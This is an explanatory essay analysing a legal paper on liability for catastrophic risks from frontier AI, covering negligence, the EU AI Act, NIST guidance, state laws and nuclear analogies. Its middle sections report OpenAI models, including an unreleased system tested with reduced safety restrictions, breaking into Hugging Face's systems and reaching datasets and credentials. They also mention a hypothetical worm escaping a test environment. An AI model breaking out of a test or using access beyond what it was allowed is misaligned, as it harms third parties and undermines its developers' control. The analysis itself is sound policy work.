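# Aidan Kierans and coauthors on liability for catastrophic risks in frontier AI development

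## The paper, its authors and the legal ideas it uses

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, already have a legal duty to manage catastrophic risks and to document how they do so. Developers would keep records of tests, newly discovered capabilities, risk decisions and safeguards throughout a model's development. If one of their models helped cause a disaster, such as a long power grid failure, a court would have to decide who pays and on what legal basis. The decision would depend largely on what the developer knew about the model, how it tested the model and how it responded to the results, and much of that information stays inside the company.

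Kierans and coauthors make a legal argument for the duty that combines the ordinary law of negligence with a voluntary risk framework from NIST, the US standards institute. They also compare frontier AI development with four industries that have older rules for dangerous failures: nuclear power, aviation, medicine and cybersecurity. Finally, they argue that documented safety would benefit developers, regulators and standards bodies. The paper contains no experiments, so its conclusions depend on whether the premises are true and the analogies hold.

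### Authors and versions

Aidan Kierans is a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Connecticut. Since 2024, Kierans has also worked as a contractor in OpenAI's red-teaming network, whose members attack models to find their weaknesses, and has tested an early build of Operator, an agent that controls a computer. This work gave Kierans some first-hand knowledge of how a developer gathers safety evidence before release. In a short Future of Life Institute profile, *Aidan Kierans*, Kierans mentions bachelor's degrees in computer science and philosophy and calls the existential and catastrophic risks from AI "unacceptable".

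Kaley Rittichier and Utku Sonsayar belong to the university's philosophy department. Sonsayar is a graduate student working mostly on language and mind, according to the ECOM Research Group's *Graduate Students* page. Avijit Ghosh is an applied policy researcher at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and an associate of the Connecticut laboratory where Kierans works, according to *Avijit Ghosh*, a profile by the Washington think tank ITIF. The paper's affiliations include no law school. Its central claim is about what a court would hold, so that claim needs more checking than the parts about AI, though the lack of a law school affiliation doesn't show that it is wrong.

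Two versions of the preprint exist. The first, dated 1 May 2025, is from a Tokyo conference on AI safety, which Kierans lists as the Technical AI Safety Conference (TAIS). It has three authors, covers three industries, and includes a call for mandatory documentation. The second version adds Ghosh as an author and cybersecurity as an industry, along with a timetable and replies to objections. The authors now argue that transparency serves every party.

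The change of emphasis makes the paper easier to attack. A call for legislators to require documentation could be right even if developers lost money by it, whereas a claim that every party gains is wrong if even one doesn't. Kierans lists the work as submitted to the 2025 conference on Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Society (AIES), so "preprint" is still the safe description.

### Negligence and its alternatives

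The paper builds on negligence, a part of tort law, which sets out when one party must compensate another for harm. A claimant in negligence must prove four things: that the defendant owed a duty of care, that the defendant breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that there was real damage. All four are present if a shopkeeper sees oil on the floor and leaves it there, and a customer slips and breaks a wrist.

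Duty, breach and causation are harder to establish against a frontier developer, while damage is easy to establish after a catastrophe. Whether a developer owes a duty to strangers who never used its product is debatable. A breach means falling short of reasonable care, and someone has to define reasonable care for a field that is only a few years old. Causation is hard to establish when a third party misuses the model, because the developer will blame the misuser. Kierans and colleagues focus mostly on duty and breach, but the records they want would also help with causation, since a dated test result can show that the developer knew of a dangerous capability and released the model anyway.

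One argument for counting paperwork as part of reasonable care comes from a rule of thumb that the American judge Learned Hand formulated in 1947. A party is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden B is smaller than the probability P of the accident times the size L of the loss, or B < P × L. Suppose, with invented numbers, that careful records would lower the yearly chance of a $100 billion accident from two in ten thousand to one in ten thousand. Expected harm would fall by $10 million a year, so a developer that refused to spend $3 million on the records would be careless. With losses this large, even a tiny reduction in probability justifies a fairly expensive precaution, which supports the authors' argument. But nobody has a good estimate of P for an AI catastrophe, and a defendant could argue for a value low enough to reverse the result.

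The fourth element of negligence is damage, so a developer that keeps no safety records and harms nobody cannot be sued for negligence, however careless it was. This means the duty of care, if it exists, gives outsiders no general right to see the records before harm occurs. It influences developers through fear of a later lawsuit, and a company that thinks a catastrophe unlikely, or expects to be bankrupt after one, has less to fear. The statement "already owes a duty to document" is therefore weaker than it sounds, at least in tort law.

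Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. In the essay *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Weil gives the example of a neighbour whose pet tiger bites off your hand. The neighbour owes you compensation even if the cage was a good one. Courts apply strict liability to activities they consider abnormally dangerous, and Weil would treat frontier AI development in much the same way.

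Kierans and colleagues never mention strict liability, but others have since proposed it. Tsalidis's (2026) *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* is a model bill for US states that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, on the ground that their work is an ultra-hazardous activity. The bill comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk and whose community of researchers includes Kierans. In a one-page case for the bill, the Future of Life Institute (2026) argues that victims cannot prove negligence when only a few laboratories have access to the evidence on design, training and safety choices.

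Kierans and colleagues begin with nearly the same complaint, that opacity makes liability hard to establish. They want the evidence to exist so that the ordinary test of care can work, while the institute wants a test that doesn't require victims to have evidence about care.

There is a respectable legal case for staying with negligence. The legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan, writing in the Yale Journal on Regulation, offers a qualified defence of it for the development and release of foundation models (the large, versatile models on which other AI products run), and calls it the common law's "most general and flexible cause of action". But the paper by Kierans and coauthors has a gap. A developer could keep perfect records, take every precaution a reasonable company would take, and still cause a catastrophe, and under negligence the victims would get nothing. This is plausible for a technology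 whose makers admit they do not fully understand it, and a paper about catastrophic liability ought to address it. Strict liability has a different weakness. It gives developers a reason to look for dangers early, because they must pay for harm even if they were careful, but it does not oblige them to disclose what they find.

Kierans and colleagues also use two devices that limit what a defendant owes. A liability cap is a legal maximum on the payment for one accident. For example, an airline that loses a suitcase full of jewellery ordinarily owes the passenger no more than a fixed sum. A safe harbour protects a party from some liability if it meets stated conditions, as when a passer-by who gives first aid in good faith is immune from a lawsuit over a cracked rib. Both devices can make a legal regime more acceptable to the companies it covers, but they also shift part of the loss to others,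 usually the victims or the taxpayer. A cap shifts more of the loss as the size of the possible accident increases.

### High-risk systems and systemic risk

The authors draw on the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, to specify the kind of danger they mean. The Act has separate rules for AI systems and for the models inside them. It regulates systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025).

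The paper's example is software that ranks job applicants, which is a high-risk AI system because its purpose is one that can unfairly shut people out of work. The same software would not be high-risk if it were used to sort holiday photographs. The hiring tool may be built on a general-purpose model that also writes code, answers chemistry questions and runs thousands of other products. Any danger from that model's capabilities exists whether or not anyone uses it for hiring.

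The Act calls that second danger systemic risk, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces the definition. Systemic risk is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and has a significant effect on the EU market, because of either the models' reach or actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It can also spread at scale along the value chain, from the model to everything that others build on it. While an unfair hiring tool harms its applicants, a flaw in the underlying model could harm the users of every product that contains it. A model that can plan a cyberattack is dangerous even if it isn't part of any product.

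A model enters the systemic-risk class under the European Commission's *Article 51* if suitable technical tools and benchmarks show that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes high-impact capabilities once training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) in total. A common approximation is that training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) per token (a word or piece of a word). By that estimate, a model with 100 billion parameters exceeds this threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

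The European Commission uses the criteria in Annex XIII for its own decisions. As adopted in 2024 and reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the criteria include the kinds of input and output a model handles, its benchmark results, its autonomy and the tools it can use, and its number of users. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to it. Autonomy and tool use may matter most, since the Commission has said they can be decisive for the models inside AI agents.

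The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but left Article 51 unchanged. The consolidated text of 27 July keeps the 10^25 figure, the two ways a model can enter the class and the reference to Annex XIII. The Commission can change the threshold on its own through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, and people have been pressing it to do so. MLex, a regulatory news service, reported in August 2025 that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare local firms, and that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. By April 2026 the Commission had still not committed itself, according to Bertuzzi (2026), who expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months.

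This matters because the paper is about frontier AI. In 2023, when lawmakers were settling on a threshold of 10^25 operations, only a handful of models exceeded it. If dozens exceed it, the legal class includes many models well behind the leaders, and a duty that seems reasonable for the three or four richest laboratories would also fall on much smaller companies.

### Why the duty would begin in development

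Kierans and colleagues conclude from the difference between the hiring tool and its model that the duty of care has to start while the model is still in development. A danger that comes from use should be examined when someone chooses the use, but systemic risk comes from capabilities, which a model acquires in training, before it has any customers. By release, the developer has already chosen which tests to run, seen the results, and decided to carry on, so records that begin at release leave out the decisions a court would most want to examine.

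The Act partly supports their argument. Article 55, as given in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce the risks that arise while they develop a model, as well as those from its release and use, and to document their adversarial testing. The compute threshold also fits the argument, because a developer can count operations during training and knows it has crossed the threshold before anyone outside has access to the model.

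But Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or goes into service, except for tests in real-world conditions, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act. The most likely way to reconcile the two provisions is that a provider that releases a model must account for the risks of having developed it, while one that never releases it may owe nothing under the Act. That duty is narrower than the one the authors need. A European statute also would not bind an American court on the meaning of reasonable care, so the Act is more useful to them as a description of the danger than as a source of the duty.

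It is disputed how far a company can avoid the EU AI Act by keeping a model in-house. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, has an exception for models used purely for internal processes, but it excludes systemic-risk models. The Commission's *General FAQ* extends providers' obligations to models used in internal processes that are essential to a service for third parties or that affect people's rights in the Union. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that companies cannot assume in-house models are out of scope. The Act seems hardest to apply to a model that runs only on a laboratory's servers in California, for the laboratory's own research.

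Harm to third parties from a model used only inside its developer is no longer hypothetical. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, Ghosh's employer when the paper came out. Andrš reports that, by OpenAI's own account, the model with the broadest confirmed role was a research model for internal use only. Kierans and colleagues had no such case to cite in 2025, and it supports their claim about timing better than any evidence they could offer then. It is weaker evidence about the law, since the intrusion was not a catastrophe and does not show how a court would rule on negligence.

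European regulators have begun to ask about such incidents. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to evaluate models before release, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November how many incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices in response. A developer that kept records only from release would have trouble answering the last question for a model it never released.

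## Whether voluntary safety standards already bind AI developers

Kierans and colleagues think that many frontier developers are already in breach of a duty of care, even without a federal law on AI safety. Their argument has four premises:

- American courts judge care by what is reasonable, even where an industry usually does less.
- The NIST framework describes reasonable practice for AI, including a plan to halt work on a system that is too dangerous.
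- Frontier developers have publicly acknowledged catastrophic risks and endorsed standards of this kind.
- Many of these developers have no plan to halt.

If all four premises are true, a developer without a plan is in breach. The argument requires no new legislation, which made it attractive in 2025, when the House of Representatives had just passed a bill that would have stopped the states from regulating AI. The premise about courts is the strongest of the four, although the case behind it differs from the authors' description.

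### The tugboat case

In March 1928 the tugs Montrose and Hooper were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York. They passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered, around midnight on 8 March in fair weather. A gale caught them off the New Jersey coast the next day, and one barge from each tow later sank with its coal. The weather bureau at Arlington had broadcast a forecast of strengthening winds on the evening of 8 March, and four other tows had already taken shelter after an earlier, milder report. The masters of the Montrose and Hooper heard neither report because their personally owned radio sets did not work.

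On appeal in *The T.J. Hooper*, Hand (1932) found the tugs unseaworthy without working radios and upheld their share of the liability. Hand, who later devised the B < P × L test, noted that a suitable set cost little and was reasonably reliable. Tug companies had not generally adopted radios, but that did not settle the question. Common prudence is usually reasonable prudence, Hand wrote, "but strictly it is never its measure", because a whole trade may lag behind. Courts decide what care requires, and some precautions are so important that even universal neglect does not excuse omitting them.

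Kierans and colleagues misdescribe the tugboat ruling in *The T.J. Hooper*. They say that going without a radio was common practice and that the court compared the price of a receiver with the value of the lost cargo. Judge Hand found "no custom at all", since one company supplied its tugs with radios and the others left the matter to their crews. He mentioned the low cost of a radio but never compared it with the value of the cargo. The trial judge had gone further and found that carrying a radio was almost a universal practice on coastwise tugs. The mistake about custom is a common one. In 2003 a New Jersey appeals court also described the ruling as going against a custom, according to the list of later citations in Go Syfert's *The Tj Hooper*.

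So Hand didn't need his remark about universal neglect to decide the case. He ruled more narrowly that a court may fault members of a trade for not taking a cheap and useful precaution that others in the trade have adopted. On that reasoning, a developer with no plan to halt is more likely to be found negligent if its rivals have one than if nobody does.

Later courts have relied on the broader remark anyway. One decision that Go Syfert lists, a Vermont case, cites a 1974 Washington State ruling about glaucoma. The Washington court found eye doctors negligent for not testing for the disease, even though their profession did not routinely test patients under 40. Even in medical malpractice, where custom has been especially influential, the American Law Institute's 2024 restatement of the law lets customary practice inform the standard of care but not determine it, according to UNLV's *The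 Custom-Based Standard of Care*.

Custom still has a lot of influence in practice. Parchomovsky (2008) argues in *Torts and innovation* that courts presume a defendant was negligent if they departed from an industry's safety customs, which penalises people who invent something better. In the essay's hypothetical example, a doctor finds a way to stabilise accident victims that injures 2% of them, compared with 5% for the usual method. The doctor would still be more likely to lose a lawsuit than colleagues who kept to the usual method. By the same logic, an AI developer that follows its rivals' practices has a decent defence, while one that replaces a standard safety test with a better one takes a legal risk.

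Kierans and colleagues cite Richard Epstein's *The Path to the T. J. Hooper* (1992), a history of custom in tort law, for the tugboat case. Epstein is an odd ally for them, because his later essay *Some Reflections on Custom in the IP Universe* defends the use of custom in a wide range of tort and contract cases. That position has some merit, since custom makes verdicts more predictable and protects defendants from the whims of a jury. Kierans and colleagues are right that custom doesn't settle the question of care, but following it can still help a defendant considerably.

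### What NIST suggests

A court that looks beyond custom still has to decide what reasonable care involves. Kierans and colleagues would have it look to NIST, which published its general *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* in January 2023 and a companion profile for generative AI (GAI) in 2024. Action GV-1.3-007 in the profile is to devise "a plan to halt development or deployment of a GAI system" if the system poses "unacceptable negative risk".

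NIST lists this as a "Suggested Action" in a document that accompanies a voluntary framework. It adds that each organisation should work out which suggestions are relevant to its own use of AI. The one-sentence action doesn't define unacceptable risk or specify who should make the decision, so a company could comply with a one-page plan that it never expects to use. Even if a court adopted the suggestion as a measure of care, companies could easily meet it.

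NIST also limited the profile to risks that had empirical evidence behind them in mid-2024, leaving out speculative risks from more advanced systems. A defendant could therefore argue that the profile doesn't cover a model escaping its developer's control, which is one of the catastrophes Kierans and colleagues have in mind. That defence would be much weaker after a cyberattack or an attack with a biological weapon, because NIST links the plan for halting to both dangers.

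Kierans and colleagues build their claim of breach on the plan to halt, but two other suggestions in the profile, which they don't mention, would have helped them more. GV-1.5-003 is to keep a history of tests and evaluations under a document retention policy, which is close to the safety documentation they want. GV-1.3-003 is to prepare a test plan and a response policy for dangerous capabilities, including offensive cyber capabilities, before developing highly capable models.

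Kierans and coauthors describe the legal status of voluntary safety standards in two ways. In the introduction, they write that the standards "already carry legal force" through tort law, but in their replies to objections they say, correctly, that the standards are "not automatically binding" and that courts only use them as evidence.

The strength of the evidence depends on the kind of standard. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) write in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that courts generally treat a failure to follow an industry's safety standards and best practices as strong evidence of negligence. But they mean standards that the industry widely follows, whereas Kierans and colleagues complain that many developers ignore the plan to halt. A federal appeals court wrote in 2013 that even formal industry standards do not settle whether someone was negligent.

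The jury has much freedom here. Abraham (2001), in *The Trouble With Negligence*, gives the example of a homeowner who shovels snow off the front steps but leaves a little behind. It melts and refreezes, and a visitor slips. The jury may hear about the railing, the sunlight and the neighbours' habits, but unless a statute or ordinance requires a particular precaution, its absence is only "an optional basis for the negligence decision". Abraham concludes that the jury creates the norm it applies, and another jury might create a different one.

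A victim's lawyer can put a NIST suggestion before the jury, much like evidence of common practice, and the jury can give it as much weight as it likes. The claim that developers are "already" in breach is therefore a prediction about what juries would decide. That prediction is reasonable for a company that acknowledges a grave danger and has no idea when it would stop work.

Texas wrote NIST's generative AI profile into its 2025 AI law. A company that substantially complies with the profile, or with another recognised framework, has a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review. The law deals mainly with systems built for harmful purposes, such as inciting self-harm, and private citizens can't sue under it. It gives companies an incentive to follow NIST's advice but doesn't make it negligent to ignore it.

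### What developers had promised

In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic acknowledged the risk of extinction from AI by signing a statement that put it alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that such statements make it harder for a company to plead that a disaster was unforeseeable.

The evidence that AI companies endorsed NIST's standards is weaker. It consists mostly of the voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from them in 2023. The companies undertook to work towards sharing information about risks, and the text lists the NIST framework as one example of a forum or mechanism for developing and adopting shared standards. They did not promise to follow the framework. They also could not have had the plan to halt in mind, because NIST published it a year later. Kierans and colleagues nevertheless describe the companies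 as having "committed to following NIST standards".

Kierans and coauthors cite a single source from 2024 as evidence that many developers lack a plan, and they allow that unpublished policies may exist. By the end of 2023, two leading developers had published rules for stopping. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy provided for a pause in training if the company's safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework barred further development of a model whose risk remained "critical" after safeguards. It is fair to doubt that either company would have kept to its rule under commercial pressure, but each had a plan of the kind NIST suggests. Under the narrower ruling in the tugboat case, these plans also strengthen the case against any developer that had none.

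In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused major training runs for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face and other services, Fortune (2026) reported. The pause shows that OpenAI can stop training, but not that it had decided beforehand what would make it stop. A claimant suing in late 2026 would need to examine each defendant's current policy, because a 2024 survey is too old to establish what that policy contains.

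### From a missing plan to a liable company

Even if a jury found it careless to have no plan, the victim would still have to show that the missing plan led to the harm. This was easier to show in the tugboat case. With a working radio the tugs would have received the forecast, and the master of the Montrose testified that he would have taken shelter after such a report. If an AI company had no plan to halt, the victim would have to show that, with one, someone at the company would have recognised the danger in time, decided that it was unacceptable and stopped the work, and that stopping would have prevented the harm. Kierans and colleagues say that a company would be liable for damages that "follow from" the lack of a plan, but they don't explain how anyone would prove this.

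According to van der Merwe and colleagues, the developer could also argue that a criminal's misuse of the model was unforeseeable, and under the modern approach, unforeseeable misuse breaks the chain of causation. They expect states to differ on AI misuse, as they already do on whether gun manufacturers are liable for mass shootings.

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face avoids that problem because no criminal was involved. Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, that an autonomous AI agent system had entered part of its production infrastructure. The system had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no evidence of tampering with the platform's public models and datasets. Five days later OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach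 of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. TechSpot reported that the models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced unreleased system, which OpenAI was testing with reduced safety restrictions.

Hugging Face could probably establish that OpenAI owed it a duty of care. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that a company owes a duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, whether or not they are customers. In 2024 they imagined a similar accident, in which researchers testing a model prompt it to write a computer worm, and the worm escapes the test environment and damages machines around the world. Given that published scenario and many similar warnings, OpenAI would struggle to argue that an escape from a test was unforeseeable.

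Breach is more open to dispute. According to TechSpot, some security researchers blamed human error in how OpenAI set up the test. According to MLex's *OpenAI issues technical report on Hugging Face hack* (2026), OpenAI published a 38-page technical report on 26 August after working with the security firm CrowdStrike and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research. The report includes steps to prevent a repetition. American rules of evidence generally stop a claimant from using later safety improvements to prove earlier carelessness, so those steps and the pause in training would not help Hugging Face much, though the report's account of what went wrong might.

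The plan to halt is not much use in this case. It would have prevented the intrusion only if OpenAI had judged the models too dangerous before the test began, and such tests are meant to find out how dangerous a model is. A jury would probably focus more on whether OpenAI took reasonable care to contain the test. NIST's suggestion about a test plan and response policy for cyber capabilities is more relevant to that question.

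Causation would be easier to prove than in most AI cases, since OpenAI has acknowledged that its models carried out the intrusion. Hugging Face would still have to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented it.

The hardest element to establish is damage. Hugging Face had to investigate the intrusion, using an open model to review more than 17,000 actions by the intruding system, and deal with exposed data and credentials. These losses are real, but negligence law mostly compensates injuries to people and physical damage to property. Abraham writes that courts rarely impose negligence liability for intangible losses unless an existing norm defines the required conduct. It is doubtful that a voluntary suggestion from NIST qualifies as such a norm. Hugging Face might therefore prove that OpenAI's carelessness caused the intrusion, yet recover very little.

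Hugging Face may never seek damages. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, has asked OpenAI to release complete records of the models' activity and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for cybersecurity research. TechSpot presented these requests as an alternative to damages, but quoted no promise not to sue. Delangue has also said he strongly believes OpenAI had no malicious intent. Intent would matter in a criminal case, and Hugging Face did report the intrusion to law enforcement, but a company can be negligent without intending harm.

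Commercial interests also make a lawsuit less likely. In September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI has been a major customer of Nvidia. Few companies want to sue a major customer, and without a lawsuit no court will rule on what care OpenAI owed. This is a general weakness of relying on tort law. Van der Merwe and colleagues observe that most viable claims settle before judgment, so judges get few chances to develop the rules.

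### State laws on frontier AI

State legislatures have acted without waiting for the courts. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they incorporate national and international standards, and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. A developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so promises that used to be voluntary are now enforceable. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, though whistleblowers can bring their own suits over retaliation.

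New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, or face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. This law also leaves enforcement to the state and creates no private right to sue.

Illinois has gone further on checking compliance with SB 315, which was signed in July 2026 and takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028 and could help with the problem of companies writing plans they don't intend to use, because an outsider could compare a company's written commitments with its conduct.

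These laws may help a future victim more than NIST's suggestions can. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts often treat the violation of a statute as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence if the statute was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. A victim can usually rely on the violation in an ordinary negligence case even if the statute gives no private right to sue. Courts typically treat compliance as necessary but not sufficient for reasonable care, so a developer that obeyed the statute could still be found negligent. A victim could still use the NIST framework to argue that a developer should have done more than the statute required, or to support a suit against a smaller developer that the new laws don't cover.

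## What the paper borrows from nuclear power, aviation, medicine and cybersecurity

Courts have few AI cases to draw on when deciding what counts as careful AI development, so Kierans and colleagues turn to industries with a longer history of dangerous failures. Some people would apply those industries' rules to AI developers almost unchanged, some would borrow selectively, and others think AI is too unusual for the comparison to help much.

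Kierans and colleagues match each instrument they borrow to a type of harm. They take liability limits and governance records from nuclear power for rare disasters that cost more than anyone can pay, and documentation and outside checks from aviation for failures in complex software. They take disclosure duties from medicine for harm whose cause is hard to trace, and a way to report flaws before attackers exploit them from cybersecurity. This approach is sensible because each comparison only has to hold for the feature they borrow.

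### Fukushima and governance records

Japan had formal procedures for managing nuclear risk when a tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011. Drawing on Juraku and Sugawara (2021), Kierans and colleagues conclude that governance documents can hide danger if the people who write them only want to look compliant. *Structural Ignorance of Expertise in Nuclear Safety Controversies*, the 2021 paper, uses documents and interviews to trace three tools of Japanese nuclear safety: probabilistic risk assessment (which estimates how likely various chains of failures are), numerical safety goals, and SPEEDI (a computer system for forecasting where radioactive material would spread).

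Juraku and Sugawara use "strategic overlooking" to mean, roughly, the habit of listing an awkward problem as a future task and then never taking it up. Some Japanese experts recognised long before 2011 that earthquakes, tsunamis and other external events might be the largest danger to the country's reactors. In the 1990s, key regulatory experts intended the industry to include such events in its second round of safety reviews, ten years after the first, but the industry mostly left out those other than earthquakes. A wider assessment might have produced numbers that contradicted the industry's public claim that its plants were "absolutely safe". An AI developer could do something similar by describing the same untested danger as "future work" in the safety report for every new model.

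Kierans and colleagues present Juraku and Sugawara's study as an explanation of the disaster, but most of it is about why a drastic reform afterwards changed so little. In 2012 Japan set up a new regulator, independent of the agency that promotes nuclear power. Juraku and Sugawara argue that the regulator presented its value judgements as pure science and avoided open debate about trade-offs, presumably because any relaxation of the rules would have looked like a favour to industry. *Catastrophic Liability* recommends that developers set up independent safety boards to prevent strategic overlooking. Such boards may be a good idea, but in Japan the overlooking continued after the regulator became independent.

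Kierans and colleagues want NIST to publish detailed governance templates based on nuclear practice, but Juraku and Sugawara's study gives reason to doubt that approach. According to the study, Japan's nuclear sector tended to import finished tools from abroad to avoid arguments, and ignored the controversies that had shaped them. For example, "risk governance" was originally a framework for handling uncertain and ambiguous evidence, but several utilities reduced it to in-house committees and more public relations. Kierans and colleagues do ask for evidence of "active engagement" with safety problems, but a company can also fill in that part of a form without engaging with them.

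They also recommend guarding against "automated decision-making about risks". Juraku and Sugawara use the phrase to mean that officials wanted a number to settle questions that required judgement, not that computers were making the decisions. The equivalent for a developer would be to release every model that scores below some threshold on a test of dangerous capabilities, without asking whether the test measures the right thing. Shunsuke Kondo, who led the introduction of safety goals in Japan, later regretted basing them on the public's exposure to radiation rather than on the probability of contaminating land outside the plant, since contamination can destroy whole communities.

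### A mock trial about nuclear security

Kierans and colleagues also argue that good governance records help courts judge an operator's care. They cite Decker and Rauhut's *Incentivizing Good Governance Beyond Regulatory Minimums* (2021), which came out of a multi-year project on nuclear security. The project looked for incentives that would lead operators to do more than regulators require against sabotage, theft and cyberattack. It did not study reactor accidents. Decker and Rauhut assessed the importance of standards and developed a "Good Governance Template" that operators could use to show due care. They found that incentives "are developing" in insurance, credit and other ratings, but this doesn't establish that operators with better records pay less after a disaster.

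*Lifting the Lid on Nuclear Liability* (Umayam, Rauhut and Kempfer, 2018) describes a mock trial in London that tested a draft template of this kind before real judges. In the fictional case, an employee of the "Silverstrand" nuclear plant, under the influence of a terrorist organisation, sabotages the plant with malware. The reactor shuts down without releasing radiation, but the power fails during a heatwave, several people die, and the losses run to billions of dollars. The plant's managers had rejected several recommendations from a security audit, partly to save money and partly because no regulation required them.

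The judges held the managers liable in both the civil and the criminal case. They found the governance template useful because it explained how and why managers had made their decisions, but it "cannot stand alone as proof" of due care. They would have considered it in sentencing. The audit probably mattered more to the outcome, since it showed that management knew about the weaknesses and didn't fix them. Courts would probably treat any test result that an AI developer ignores the same way.

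A stronger claim, that nuclear operators remain liable for harm by third parties if their security was inadequate, probably also comes from the mock trial. Kierans and colleagues call this a precedent for holding AI companies responsible when others misuse their models. Participants in the mock trial reached that conclusion by relying on a 1999 English case in which a stranger opened an unsecured tap on a company's diesel tank and the diesel ran into a river. The House of Lords held that the company had caused the pollution. But that was a prosecution for a pollution offence, and in 2007 the Lords declined to apply its reasoning to a manslaughter case. An American judge hearing a negligence claim about AI could find the argument persuasive, but would not have to follow it.

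### The Price-Anderson Act

A limit on liability is the most concrete thing Kierans and colleagues borrow from nuclear power. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when the prevailing view was that companies would not build commercial reactors without a limit on liability. The Act combines the limit with compulsory insurance, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the figures for July 2025.

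Each reactor site must have $500 million of private liability insurance, the most that insurers currently sell. The average premium is about $1.5 million a year per site. If an accident costs more than $500 million, all the reactor owners in the scheme share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors, these payments could reach about $15 billion. A surcharge of up to 5% and the site's own insurance bring the total to about $16.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). The industry owes nothing beyond that, and Congress would have to decide whether to compensate the remaining victims and where to find the money.

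After a severe release of radiation, operators must also waive most of their legal defences, so victims don't have to prove that anyone was careless. This makes the arrangement much closer to strict liability with a ceiling than to negligence with a ceiling. Kierans and colleagues correctly report that the ceiling equals the maximum insurance available to the industry and doesn't limit the actual damage, but they leave out the shared payments and the waived defences. If Congress copied only the ceiling, AI developers would get the same benefit as reactor owners without making the main concession that reactor owners made for it.

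In the first version, Kierans and coauthors also write that the cap ensures quick compensation. The insurance speeds up payment more than the cap does. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, insurers had money available for families by the time the governor recommended that some of them leave, although the last of the litigation ended only in 2003. Total payments came to about $71 million, so the accident never tested the shared fund. In a much larger accident, the Act would limit each reactor's contribution to $24.7 million a year, so the fund would take more than six years to pay out in full. The fund might also be far too small. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that public damages from Fukushima, where three reactors released radiation, exceeded $90 billion. The Act would cap liability for a similar American accident at $47.8 billion.

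Kierans and colleagues would offer a liability cap to AI developers that obtain a federal safety certificate. They considered compulsory certification in the first version, but expected the industry to block it. Under Price-Anderson, the cap applies to every licensed reactor, and nobody may run a commercial reactor in the United States without a licence. The government can therefore impose safety rules on operators whether or not they find the cap attractive. A voluntary scheme would have to attract developers with the cap alone, and the companies with the weakest safety practices might prefer to stay out.

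A liability cap can also discourage spending on safety. Suppose a $50 million safeguard would reduce the chance of a $100 billion accident from 1% to 0.9%. It would save society an expected $100 million, more than it costs, so Learned Hand's test would require it. But if the law capped the developer's liability at $16 billion, the safeguard would reduce the developer's expected payments by only $16 million, even if the developer were certain to be held liable for any accident. The developer would be $34 million better off without the safeguard.

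Now suppose there is no cap but the developer's total assets are $16 billion. The safeguard again saves it only $16 million, because bankruptcy limits its losses to what it has. The cap therefore makes no difference to this company. It does the most damage to the incentives of a company rich enough to pay the full $100 billion, which without a cap would save $100 million and buy the safeguard. Some of the companies developing frontier models are that rich, so the certificate has to make the safeguard compulsory. If the certificate only required records, the company could skip the safeguard as long as it recorded that decision.

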